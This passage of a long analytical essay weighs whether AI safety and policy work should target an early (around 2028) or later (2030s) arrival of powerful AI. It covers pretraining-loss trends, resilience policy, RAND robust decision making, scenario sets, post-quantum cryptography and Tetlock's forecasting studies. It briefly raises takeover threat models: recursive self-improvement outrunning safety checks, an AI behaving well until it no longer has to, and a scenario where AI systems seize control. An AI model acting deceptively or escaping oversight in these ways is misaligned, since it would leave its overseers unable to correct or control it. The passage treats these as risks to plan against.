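| People will have done 200 units by an early arrival, not 100 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 |
| A unit done now attracts one more unit in time for a late arrival | 0.0010 | 0.0012 |
| An extra unit is worth 1 divided by the square root of the total | 0.010 | 0.019 |

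In the last row, extra work loses its value more slowly as the total grows, so it matters less that the early case is neglected. Working on the early case can also be the worse choice if the problem needs some minimum amount of work. For example, if making AI safe takes at least 500 units, going from 100 units to 101 achieves nothing.

Cotton-Barratt's "soon" meant within twenty years, or by 2035. That covers both periods people now argue over, and the tenfold difference in total work came from comparing the next two decades with the five decades after that. The difference between 2028 and 2034 is smaller. If the field has so far done the equivalent of five years' work at its present rate, and the rate stays constant, it will have done seven years' worth by the end of 2028 and thirteen by the end of 2034, a ratio of 1.9. If the annual amount of work instead doubles every two years, the ratio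 is about 5.6. The invented forecaster who gave 2028 a 10% chance and 2034 a 15% chance would then value work aimed at 2028 between 1.2 and 3.7 times as highly as work aimed at 2034. This favours the near date, but a person's particular skills could easily outweigh an advantage at the lower end of that range.

### A more familiar world

Ord expects the world of 2028 to look much more like today's than the world of 2035 will, which makes near-term plans easier to get right. Delaney thinks people act more effectively when they understand the world they are acting in, and adds that today's long-range plans could become pointless if AI investment slumps for a long time or some other design replaces the language model. The reader who replied to Ord also expects a psychological benefit, because people tend to think better about something close and concrete.

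Five of Cotton-Barratt's colleagues estimated the size of this advantage. Their median estimate was that work on the early problem would prove 1.5 times as relevant as work on the later one, but one of them thought it would be only half as relevant. They were comparing periods decades apart, and two dates six years apart should differ less.

Familiarity also helps more with institutions than with the technology. A planner can be fairly sure who will be president in 2028 but badly wrong about what AI will be able to do that year. The AI Futures Project's forecasters had to revise a model of AI progress within three months. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects the company's next big improvement to bring transformative new abilities, but he doesn't know what they will be.

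The argument is most convincing for work that depends on particular people and organisations. Delaney's examples follow this pattern. Policy work inside the AI companies can be useful on very short timelines, and work on American government policy can be useful on almost any timeline, but policy in China and in middle-sized powers matters more on medium and long timelines.

### Danger and leverage

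An early arrival would probably also be more dangerous, because safety researchers would have had less time, governments would have few rules in place, and the companies might be moving very fast. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, Rodriguez, who presents a podcast for 80,000 Hours, explains how speed adds to the danger. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next version. Each round takes less time than the last, leaving less time to check that a new model is safe before it starts work on its successor.

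Delaney calls the resulting argument "firefighting". Suppose the invented forecaster thinks AI has a 40% chance of leading to catastrophe if it arrives by the end of 2029, but only a 10% chance if it arrives later. The forecaster gives arrival by the end of 2029 a 30% probability, so it adds 12 percentage points to the total risk of catastrophe, while later arrival adds 7. Early arrival therefore accounts for almost two thirds of the total risk, even though it is less likely than later arrival.

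Even when catastrophe is likely, the chance of preventing it may be small. Delaney also lists the opposite argument, "playing to your outs", a card-game phrase for assuming that the cards you need will come. By this argument, someone who thinks an early arrival is almost hopeless should work on the later dates, when people might still prevent catastrophe.

Both arguments can follow from the same S-shaped curve relating effort to the chance of success. Extra effort does little when success is almost certain or almost impossible, and most when success and failure are equally likely. On the standard version of the curve, the effect of a little more effort is proportional to the chance of success multiplied by the chance of failure. With the forecaster's figures, that product is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for an early arrival and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for a late one, so effort does nearly three times as much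 good in the early case. But if the chance of catastrophe were 95% for an early arrival and 50% for a late one, the products would be about 0.05 and 0.25, and effort would do about five times as much good in the late case. People who agree that early arrival is more dangerous can therefore draw opposite conclusions, depending on how dangerous they think it is.

Some people mainly want to make a good future better rather than prevent catastrophe, and they may have more influence if there is time to prepare. The reader who replied to Ord found this the most sympathetic objection but rejected it, while admitting to being very unsure.

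### Changing plans later

People who prepare for 2028 and turn out to be wrong can make a new plan in 2029, but they get no second chance if they wrongly prepare for 2035. Delaney calls this option value, and it's a good argument about work that people can do quickly.

The argument is weaker for work that nobody can rush at the end. If the invented forecaster starts a six-year project in January 2027, it will be ready at the end of 2032, with a 55% chance of finishing before AI arrives. If the forecaster waits until January 2029, it will be ready at the end of 2034, and the chance falls to 40%. Waiting two years reduces the project's expected value by more than a quarter, and the forecaster gains little from it, because AI has only a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Delaney accepts the point and gives the growth of the AI safety community as an example of such work.

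Delaney thinks the reasons for acting on shorter timelines are somewhat stronger and suggests aiming at about the 30th percentile, the date by which a person thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. For the invented forecaster, that is 2029, compared with a median of 2034. For the reader who replied to Ord, it is roughly early 2029, assuming a straight line between the two published figures. Ord puts the chance of AI arriving in the next five years at about 20% and reaches 50% only in 2038, so his 30th percentile falls somewhere between 2031 and 2038. Delaney offers the rule as a reason to focus on the nearer term, but with Ord's timelines it probably points to the period that Ord's readers accuse him of overrating.

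Delaney calls the rule very simplistic, since in theory people should weigh the effects of their work across every possible date. How it applies also depends on a person's position. People at the leading AI companies and in key government posts should aim at very short timelines, and secondary-school pupils at longer ones, even if they all agree about the probabilities. This gives the community as a whole a spread of plans.

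Supporters of near-term work also expect it to keep its value if AI comes late. The reader who replied to Ord thinks it transfers fairly well and usually does little harm. That seems right for much technical research, which is useful whenever AI arrives. Another reader was sceptical, saying that Anthropic and other companies had decided to lead the field and try to make AI safe because it might come soon, and had then sped up its development. A third answered that AI companies would have built AI whatever their justification. If the second reader is right, the companies' strategy has left less time before AI arrives, but none of the three offered evidence about what the companies would otherwise have done.

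Hasty rules can also do lasting harm. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on common limits based partly on how well their models predict text, and that they not cross a limit until they can monitor AI well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but saw serious drawbacks in basing a limit on this measure. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarises two of Anthropic's worries. Companies might rely more on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results and has safety problems of its own, and they might spend the pause finding better ways to train. If governments wrote such a limit into a treaty in 2027, it could still be pushing companies towards the wrong methods in 2034.

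### Signs that progress is speeding up

All of these arguments get stronger as an early arrival becomes more likely, and several measurements from late 2026 suggest that AI progress has accelerated. The most striking is in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post in which Pachocki made his proposal. It reports the company's results for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. Researchers then test the model on text it was not trained on. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. The more probability it gives to the right token, the lower its log-perplexity, also called its loss.

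GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's current test, where lower is better, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics scored about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for that model. The models with lower scores can do things that earlier ones couldn't, even though the change looks small. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks AI could set off an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

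*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from METR, examines the results for 13 models. It fits one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, with the slope changing in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one.

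The second line covers less than a year and only one company, so it provides little evidence of how long the new rate will last. It also doesn't show that AI caused the change. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. Zvi Mowshowitz likewise points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Part of the sevenfold figure therefore comes from comparing 2026 with a period when OpenAI's pretraining had stalled.

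The measurement may also be unreliable. The test text is a small amount of OpenAI's own code. GPT-4o may divide text into tokens differently from GPT-4, which could affect the scores. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

A sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls isn't a sevenfold change in AI progress, because loss leaves out everything a model gains after pretraining. Kaplan set the loss of several models beside their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report from a Chinese technology site, gives the figures for four of OpenAI's models:

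| Model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different abilities, largely because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores well below o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

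METR's investigation of Anthropic is better evidence about progress as a whole, because it looked at what finished models can do. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its main findings. METR's reported doubling rests partly on Anthropic's ability scores, which have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. It also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though it wasn't confident about that. Outsiders can't fully check its view that AI caused most of the speed-up, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

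In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests another cause for Anthropic's speed-up. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's did the same about a year later, perhaps because it got the same benefit from reinforcement learning. If so, the doubling might happen only once, whereas a speed-up that came from AI doing research could lead to further speed-ups. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also links the earlier acceleration to reasoning models. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures. The fourth, which showed none, gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

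Progress at real work may be slower than these scores suggest. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* looked at the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete inside the company with 80% reliability. Between June and October, that length grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's tests would predict. AI is improving fast, and the next one or two years deserve more attention than they did in 2025. But a doubling at one company and a steep fall in loss at another don't make an arrival by 2028 nearly certain, as it would have to be to justify neglecting the 2030s altogether.

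### Leaving later problems to AI

Some people would spend little time on the 2030s even if they expected to live through them, because they think AI will soon plan for those years better than people can. If AI matches the best experts by 2028, a policy team that spends the next five years on the problems of 2034 may produce something that AI could have produced in a week. For a sense of scale, Claude Fable 5.2 built an operating system in eight days using 1,000 subordinate agents. If all of them had worked the whole time, they would have put in almost 22 years of continuous work. AI in 2029 would also have information that planners lack today, such as who was in government, which techniques had worked and what had gone wrong. On this view, people should focus now on getting through the arrival of such AI safely, and then use it to help with later problems.

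This argument is persuasive for some problems. A government doesn't need to decide in 2026 how to tax an automated economy in 2036 if it will have much better advice in 2030 and can still change the law then. Research that consists mainly of reading, calculating and writing is also a poor use of people's time if machines will soon do it far more cheaply.

But the argument assumes AI capable of this work will arrive early. If it doesn't come until 2036, it can't help anyone plan for 2034, and people who relied on it will have lost eight years.

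It also assumes that people will be able to trust the advice. Pachocki expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and to monitoring those systems. But he thinks this progress is unlikely to be fast enough to let pretraining accelerate as much as it otherwise could. AI could then become able to write a convincing plan for the 2030s before anyone could tell whether the plan served human interests. People would need reliable ways to check the advice before depending on it, and they would need to develop them in the years before such AI arrives.

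Better planning doesn't remove every delay. AI might draft an excellent treaty in an afternoon, but governments would still have to negotiate it and find inspectors both sides trusted. People can leave a later problem to AI if solving it mostly takes thought and the solution can wait, but if it takes years of building, training or negotiation, they may have to start before AI can work out how to do it.

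## The case for preparing without predicting

Ord and Delaney both begin by assigning probabilities to dates, though they disagree about how to use a forecast. Some researchers, the best known being the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think such numbers are of very little use and would rather plan for 2033 without them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society over decades, because people and organisations adapt slowly. They acknowledge that they may be wrong, but most of the policies they recommend would still be useful if they were.

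### Where a probability comes from

Narayanan and Kapoor accept two ways of arriving at a sound probability. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do with accidents, and the other is to calculate from a precise model, as poker players do with a deck of cards. Neither works for an AI catastrophe, because nothing similar has happened before and nobody has a precise model of how one would unfold. That leaves personal judgement, and people's estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. An official who uses one of these estimates to decide whether prevention is worth its cost must also guess at the damage and the cost, so the whole calculation rests on guesses. It can also be unclear whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. Restricting who may build powerful AI might keep it away from terrorists, but it would also leave a few companies in control, and a flaw in one company's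 model could then affect everyone who relied on it.

This argument is about the chance of catastrophe and is weaker against forecasts of dates. Forecasters can extend measured trends in computing power or test scores, and soon find out whether a forecast for next year was right. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that technical abilities are easier to predict than social effects. They call the social effects three to five years ahead "anyone's guess", even if the technology stopped improving. A plan for 2033 depends on both the technology and its social effects. Someone might know roughly what AI will be able to do that year and still have no idea how voters, armies or employers will have reacted to it.

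People who refuse to put a number on a risk still judge how likely it is when they decide how to prepare. A government that spends nothing on preventing an AI takeover is acting as if one were very unlikely, even if no official has given a percentage. Narayanan and Kapoor make predictions too. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what 2027 would look like, they said it would be much like 2025. They won't describe 2035 or 2045, because they think political choices could lead to radically different futures. But their expectation of slow change still affects which dangers they would spend money on.

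### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience instead of forecasting. The scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens define resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm. A resilient hospital, for example, has paper records and spare generators, so it can keep treating patients if a storm, a faulty update or an AI-guided attack shuts down its computers. Its managers don't need to predict which of these will happen, or when.

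Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals into four groups:

- Protecting the foundations of democracy that AI could weaken, such as a free press and a fair labour market.
- Building the capacity to respond, by hiring technical experts into government, funding research on risks and making developers disclose more.
- Setting up particular defences, such as early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of accidents and legal protection for whistleblowers.
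- Spreading AI widely, through competition, several regulators instead of one, and open models that anyone can download.

"AI as Normal Technology" describes its first three groups of resilience policies as "no regret," meaning they are useful whatever AI turns out to be. The fourth would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. The paper recommends pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course. But nobody can recall a released model once thousands of people have copied it. A government deciding whether to allow a release needs some idea of how likely superintelligence is and how soon it might come, so the fourth group still requires the forecasting that resilience was supposed to avoid.

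The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) compares resilience with keeping dangerous AI out of people's hands. It argues that restricting access gains a few months at most, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Defences against later steps in an attack can last longer. Someone who gets advice from an AI on making a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA. Screening works whatever year the AI arrives, and it also stops attackers who never used AI.

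The essay's example from computer security is less comforting. For years, free programs have found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and defenders have used them well. But for a time in the early internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites, and many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. Attackers also don't have to wait for the slow organisational changes that delay AI's economic effects.

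Narayanan and Kapoor say governments have done little to build resilience because it takes legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict an AI company with a single order. Resilience therefore takes time to build and may not be ready if powerful AI arrives early. It also assumes that society can recover from the shock, which an AI takeover might not allow. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of takeover is speculative, since companies would try a system in unimportant jobs first and notice if it misbehaved. People who fear takeover reply that a capable enough system would behave well until it no longer had to.

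Some of the proposals appeal to people who reject the theory behind them. The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* calls the view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong", but accepts that the policy conclusions drawn from that view may be correct, because defences must keep up with attackers who are getting stronger.

The two researchers have also taken self-improving AI more seriously over time. In 2025 they explained that they rarely discussed it because an AI can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. Narayanan wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026) that the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. By November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were launching STABL, a research institute whose aims include making resilience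 central to AI policy and measuring progress towards self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. The three researchers see a growing gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended work. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed suggests that AI can speed up research a good deal without being able to do all of it.

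Measuring the present in this way could replace some long-range forecasting with early warning. How much a warning helps depends on how long the response takes. With a year's notice, a government could send existing security teams to its hospitals, but it couldn't train new ones.

### Robust decision making

RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, has a more formal way to plan without a forecast, called robust decision making. Robert Lempert and Steven Popper trace it to the early 1990s, when Lempert was studying climate change at RAND and Popper was studying eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes, a computer scientist, was working on how an imperfect computer model could still help people prepare for the next war instead of the last one.

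The usual approach is to use models and data to describe a best-estimate future and then choose the plan that suits it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, start from the plans instead. The method has four steps:

1. List the plans that people are seriously considering.
2. List the futures those plans might have to face, including ones that seem unlikely.
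3. Work out how each plan does in each future, and find the conditions in which it fails.
4. Revise the plans to deal with those failures, then test them again.

According to *Technical Policy Briefing Notes*, a full analysis may involve thousands or even millions of computer runs, and software then searches the results for what the failures have in common. RAND analysts did this for a water agency east of Los Angeles. In the runs, the agency's plan failed mainly when three things happened together: much less rain fell, climate change reduced the water the agency could import, and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could look for cheap ways to cope with that combination before anyone had agreed how likely it was.

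An invented example shows how this applies to planning horizons. An organisation is choosing between a sprint, which puts everything into the next two years, a long-term plan, which puts everything into the 2030s, and a mixed plan. Each plan gets two scores out of 10, one for how much good it would do if AI comes early and one for how much it would do if AI comes late. A plan's regret in each future is the best score any plan gets in that future minus its own score.

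| Plan | Score if early | Score if late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Long-term | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Mixed | 7 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The mixed plan is at most 3 points worse than the best choice in either future, though it is never the best itself. Someone who wants to minimize their largest possible regret would choose it, without predicting when AI will arrive.

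Probabilities still matter. If p is the chance of an early arrival, the sprint's expected score is 10p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 7p. The long-term plan's is 9 − 8p, and the mixed plan's is always 7. The sprint therefore has the highest expected score when p is above about 57%, the long-term plan when p is below 25%, and the mixed plan in between. If "early" means before 2029, Erdil's figure of around 20% favours the long-term plan. An equal mix of his view and Kokotajlo's, at 35% or a little more, favours the mixed plan, and a probability well above Kokotajlo's stated minimum of 50% favours the sprint. An organisation that believes early arrival is 90% likely but picks the mixed plan gives up 2.3 points on average to reduce its regret in a case it considers only 10% likely.

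The table can also make disagreements smaller, because the organisation doesn't need an exact probability, only a view on whether it is below 25%, above 57% or somewhere between. The fourth step can widen that middle range, and finding a better plan this way can do more to settle the argument than a better forecast easily could. Suppose the organisation revises the mixed plan to start much like a sprint but keep a few slow projects going, and the new version scores 9 if AI comes early and 7 if it comes late. Its largest regret falls to 2, and it has the highest expected score for any probability between 20% and 80%.

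One weakness of choosing by largest regret is that adding an option can change which existing plan wins, even when nobody has learned anything new about those plans or the future. Suppose someone adds a crash programme to the original table that scores 15 if AI comes early and 0 if it comes late. The best early score is now 15, so the mixed plan's largest regret rises to 8, while the sprint's stays at 6. The sprint now wins, even though the crash programme itself does badly, with a largest regret of 9.

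Many users of the RAND method look instead for a plan that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures. Philosophers call this robust satisficing. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) draws partly on the theory of voting to examine which version of it is easiest to defend. Planners who use this rule must also judge what score is acceptable, which they can't work out from the table. If 5 is acceptable, only the mixed plan passes in both futures. If 3 is acceptable, the sprint passes too, and if the standard is 8, no plan does.

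The larger problem for AI is that the scores are guesses. Water engineers can calculate how a plan would do in a dry decade because they have tested models of how rain, rivers and pipes behave. Nobody has a comparable model of what a research field or a treaty would achieve in a world with superintelligence. A planner who distrusts guesses about dates has little reason to trust the 7s and 9s in the table more. The method is still useful for finding when a plan would fail, because it is often obvious without calculation that a plan only works if, for example, the same company is still in the lead.

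### Five stories about AI

When no model can generate the futures, planners often write them as stories. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, wrote five for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. Two variables distinguish them, as the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* explains. One is whether AI that automates AI research makes progress fast, or whether progress is gradual. The other is whether a single dominant developer controls the most advanced AI or many compete. Each scenario has two endings:

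| Scenario | What happens | One ending | The other ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI runs short of good data and its abilities level off | Cheap, useful AI that society has time to absorb | Hackers use freely available models for waves of attacks |
| Big AI | A few companies control very capable agents | Digital workers drive growth | Companies too powerful for governments to challenge |
| Arms Race | The United States and China compete for military advantage | War | An uneasy balance among three blocs |
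| Diplomacy | A serious incident pushes governments to cooperate | A stable international regime | A pause that breeds secrecy and distrust |
| Take-off | AI improves itself beyond human oversight | Great abundance, with AI running much of society | AI systems seize control |

The two variables are a guide to the finished set, but the Centre for Future Generations used more than two to build it. It started with 25 factors that could change important decisions, then cut them to nine that were as independent of each other as possible. Each was a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents could make AI research at least three times faster, or whether the leading American developer was less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those it thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped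 the rest into about ten storylines, and revised them with help from 20 outside experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland.

The team considered giving each scenario a probability but decided against it. Readers can't estimate probabilities by counting scenarios either, because the team didn't choose scenarios by likelihood alone. For example, it left out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse. It said it did so because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because those futures were unlikely. Other exclusions did rest on forecasts. The team thought an AI arms race was unrealistic unless AI could automate AI research, so a policy that "works in every scenario" hasn't been tested against an arms race without that automation.

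In the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*, Özcan and colleagues conclude that governments need more technical experts, faster ways to change their rules, and better foresight that combines scenarios with specific numerical projections. In the Centre's *AI Preparedness*, Janků, Bogerd and colleagues look for policies that would serve Europe in all five scenarios. They started with more than forty, rated each for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance across the scenarios, and kept twenty. These include paying AI experts in government nearly as much as companies do, defending critical infrastructure with AI, and preparing national taxes for a time when fewer people work. Another is completing a single European capital market, which they judge critical in Big AI and Arms Race, where money determines who can compete, and less urgent in Plateau.

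These ratings of the twenty policies are opinions the evaluators reached through discussion, not the results of a simulation. Janků and colleagues also warn governments not to pick and choose, because the policies depend on one another and leaving some out undermines the rest. That makes the package more fragile than its individual policies. It may suit five different futures for AI, but it requires the European Union and its member states to carry out a long list of reforms, and Janků and colleagues rate the political feasibility of the capital market reform as low.

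Scenarios also go out of date. In Plateau, progress has levelled off by late 2026, which hasn't happened. In Take-off, AI has doubled the pace of work on new algorithms by the middle of the year and made overall AI progress about 1.5 times as fast, which is much closer to METR's findings at Anthropic. Progress could still stall in 2029, so preparing for a plateau still makes sense, but planners should no longer give the published version as much attention as the other scenarios. Plateau and Big AI also both end in 2029, so neither covers 2031 to 2036. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, GO-Science, has already replaced the office's 2023 set with five new scenarios built from six uncertainties.

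### Why a good story is a poor forecast

A scenario can be a good test of a plan even if it is unlikely to happen. A fire drill is worth holding even though the building will probably not burn down. Detail makes a drill more useful, since people notice that the back door is locked only when they try to leave through it. But each added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true exactly as written. If a scenario has ten steps, and each is 80% likely once the previous ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

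Readers tend to think a scenario is more likely when it includes more detail. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters about the next year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although its scenario couldn't happen without the first group's also happening. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

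Some writers use this effect deliberately. *Europe 2031* (2026) follows two fictional characters through Europe's decline because its authors want readers to feel AI's impact "in your bones". They say the story isn't a prediction and the exact dates don't matter. A vivid story may get a minister's attention, but the minister may then prepare for that future and forget the others. A sceptic who finds one implausible step in the story may dismiss the whole danger, even though the same disaster could come about in many other ways. Reading all five stories in a set of five offers some protection against both mistakes.

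### New codes for an unknown date

Cryptographers have long been preparing for a danger with no known date. The codes that protect most internet traffic rely on problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. A powerful quantum computer could solve them with Shor's algorithm.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop in April 2015 on replacing cryptography that quantum computers could break. It formally asked cryptographers for candidates in December 2016 and received 82. NIST announced its first choices in July 2022 and published three finished standards in August 2024, more than nine years after the workshop. In 2022 President Biden set 2035 as the target date for removing as much of the quantum risk as feasible. In 2016 the first benefits of this work were still five to ten years away, so a plan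 that covered only the next two years would have included none of them.

NIST didn't need to know when a quantum computer would arrive. The cryptographer Michele Mosca had proposed adding the number of years that information must stay secret to the number of years it will take to replace the codes. If a quantum computer could arrive sooner than that total, the work is already late. A hospital that must protect records for 15 years and needs 8 years to change its codes should worry about any arrival within 23 years. Someone still has to judge whether arrival in that time is likely enough to justify the expense. Mosca's rough estimate was a 1 in 7 chance that a quantum computer would break a widely used code by 2026, and a 1 in 2 chance by 2031.

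The programme was also robust in RAND's sense, because NIST considered designs based on several kinds of mathematics. In 2022 researchers broke two of the remaining candidates with ordinary computers, one in a weekend on a laptop and the other in about an hour. NIST still had designs without those weaknesses, and in 2025 it selected another as a backup.

The new codes could also help against a danger that nobody was planning for. If someone, perhaps using AI, found a way to break today's codes on ordinary computers, the replacements would already exist, and they would be safe unless they had the same weakness. The slow work on them would have been useful even though planners were wrong about which danger would come first.

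We can't tell from one success how often slow work is useful. People are more likely to remember preparations that proved useful than those for threats that never came. This success also involved some luck. Researchers broke the two failed candidates before NIST had made either a standard, but they might not have found the weaknesses until years later, when organisations already relied on the new codes.

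Cryptography was also unusually well suited to early preparation. Experts agreed on what a replacement had to do and could try to break each candidate in public. One agency could set a standard that much of the world would follow, and the new codes were worth having even if no quantum computer ever appeared. The White House estimated in 2024 that moving federal systems over would cost about $7.1 billion by 2035, a small sum for a large government over ten years. Screening DNA orders and securing hospitals share many of these advantages. An international agreement to limit advanced AI has fewer of them, because governments disagree about what it should require, it could have large downsides if the danger proves small, and no single agency can write it for everyone.

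## How well people have forecast AI several years ahead

Planning for 2034 depends on how much anyone can know about that year, and Ord, Delaney, and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about this. Old forecasts offer a test, because people have been making forecasts five or more years ahead for decades, and many can now be checked against what happened. The longest-running evidence is about politics rather than technology, and it is limited.

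### Political forecasts over 25 years

In the late 20th century, the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of expert forecasting, the Expert Political Judgment project. He asked specialists how likely various political and economic events were in the next one, three or five years. They did little better on their own subjects than outsiders, and they had trouble beating a simple rule that leaders, policies and economies would keep changing at their usual rate. Their forecasts also became less accurate the further ahead they looked, and accuracy fell faster for some regions and topics than for others.

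Tetlock denies that this work showed that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, or that nobody can forecast more than five years ahead, though people often cite it as proof of these claims. The main study had no data beyond five years. Outside that study, he had asked a few people for longer forecasts, and those for 10 and 25 years ahead had come due by 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues graded them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

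Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. They spent about a minute on each country.

The main measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if it happens, and (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. Low scores are easy to get when events are rare, so the last column below gives, for comparison, the score of someone who knew what share of the events would happen and gave that probability every time.

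| Topic | Experts | Non-experts | Same probability every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Borders and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

People could forecast some things 25 years ahead. Experts did clearly better than non-experts on nuclear weapons. When experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of having them, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. Expertise didn't help at all with forecasts about borders. Scores on those forecasts also worsened two and a half times as fast with each extra year, by about 0.005 a year compared with 0.002 for nuclear weapons.

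Averaging many people's forecasts made them more accurate, especially for forecasts 25 years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues also tested whether people understood how risk accumulates. If each year is independent, a 1% annual chance of nuclear war becomes 63% over a century. Most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance in the first five years raised that figure too little for the later periods. Planners can make the same mistake about the 2030s. Under the same assumption, a 10% annual chance of a crash in AI investment becomes 41% over five years and 65% over ten.

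This is weak evidence about AI because the sample was tiny and the conditions were easy. The researchers say they chose slow-moving variables to give forecasters a chance, and the period turned out to be calm. Only about one in eight of the nuclear candidates changed status in 25 years.

Nuclear specialists gave, on average, a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years of 1997, and non-experts gave 13%. No war came, so the specialists got the better score. If there had been a war, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the non-experts 0.73, where lower is better. People who dismiss a rare disaster score better until it happens, so a good record on ordinary questions is a poor guide to whom to trust about an AI takeover.

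There is little other evidence on forecasts this far ahead. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by Luke Muehlhauser, explains part of the reason. Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. Others are precise but can be hard to check, because the agency that measured the quantity may have stopped or the information may be secret. One forecast in the review, from 1975, was that a system of relay satellites would handle data "at gigabit rates" by 2000. A grader would have to find the system's technical records and decide whether one fast link was enough to make the forecast correct. Another, from 1980, is easy to check. It put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion.

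### Experts and superforecasters on AI

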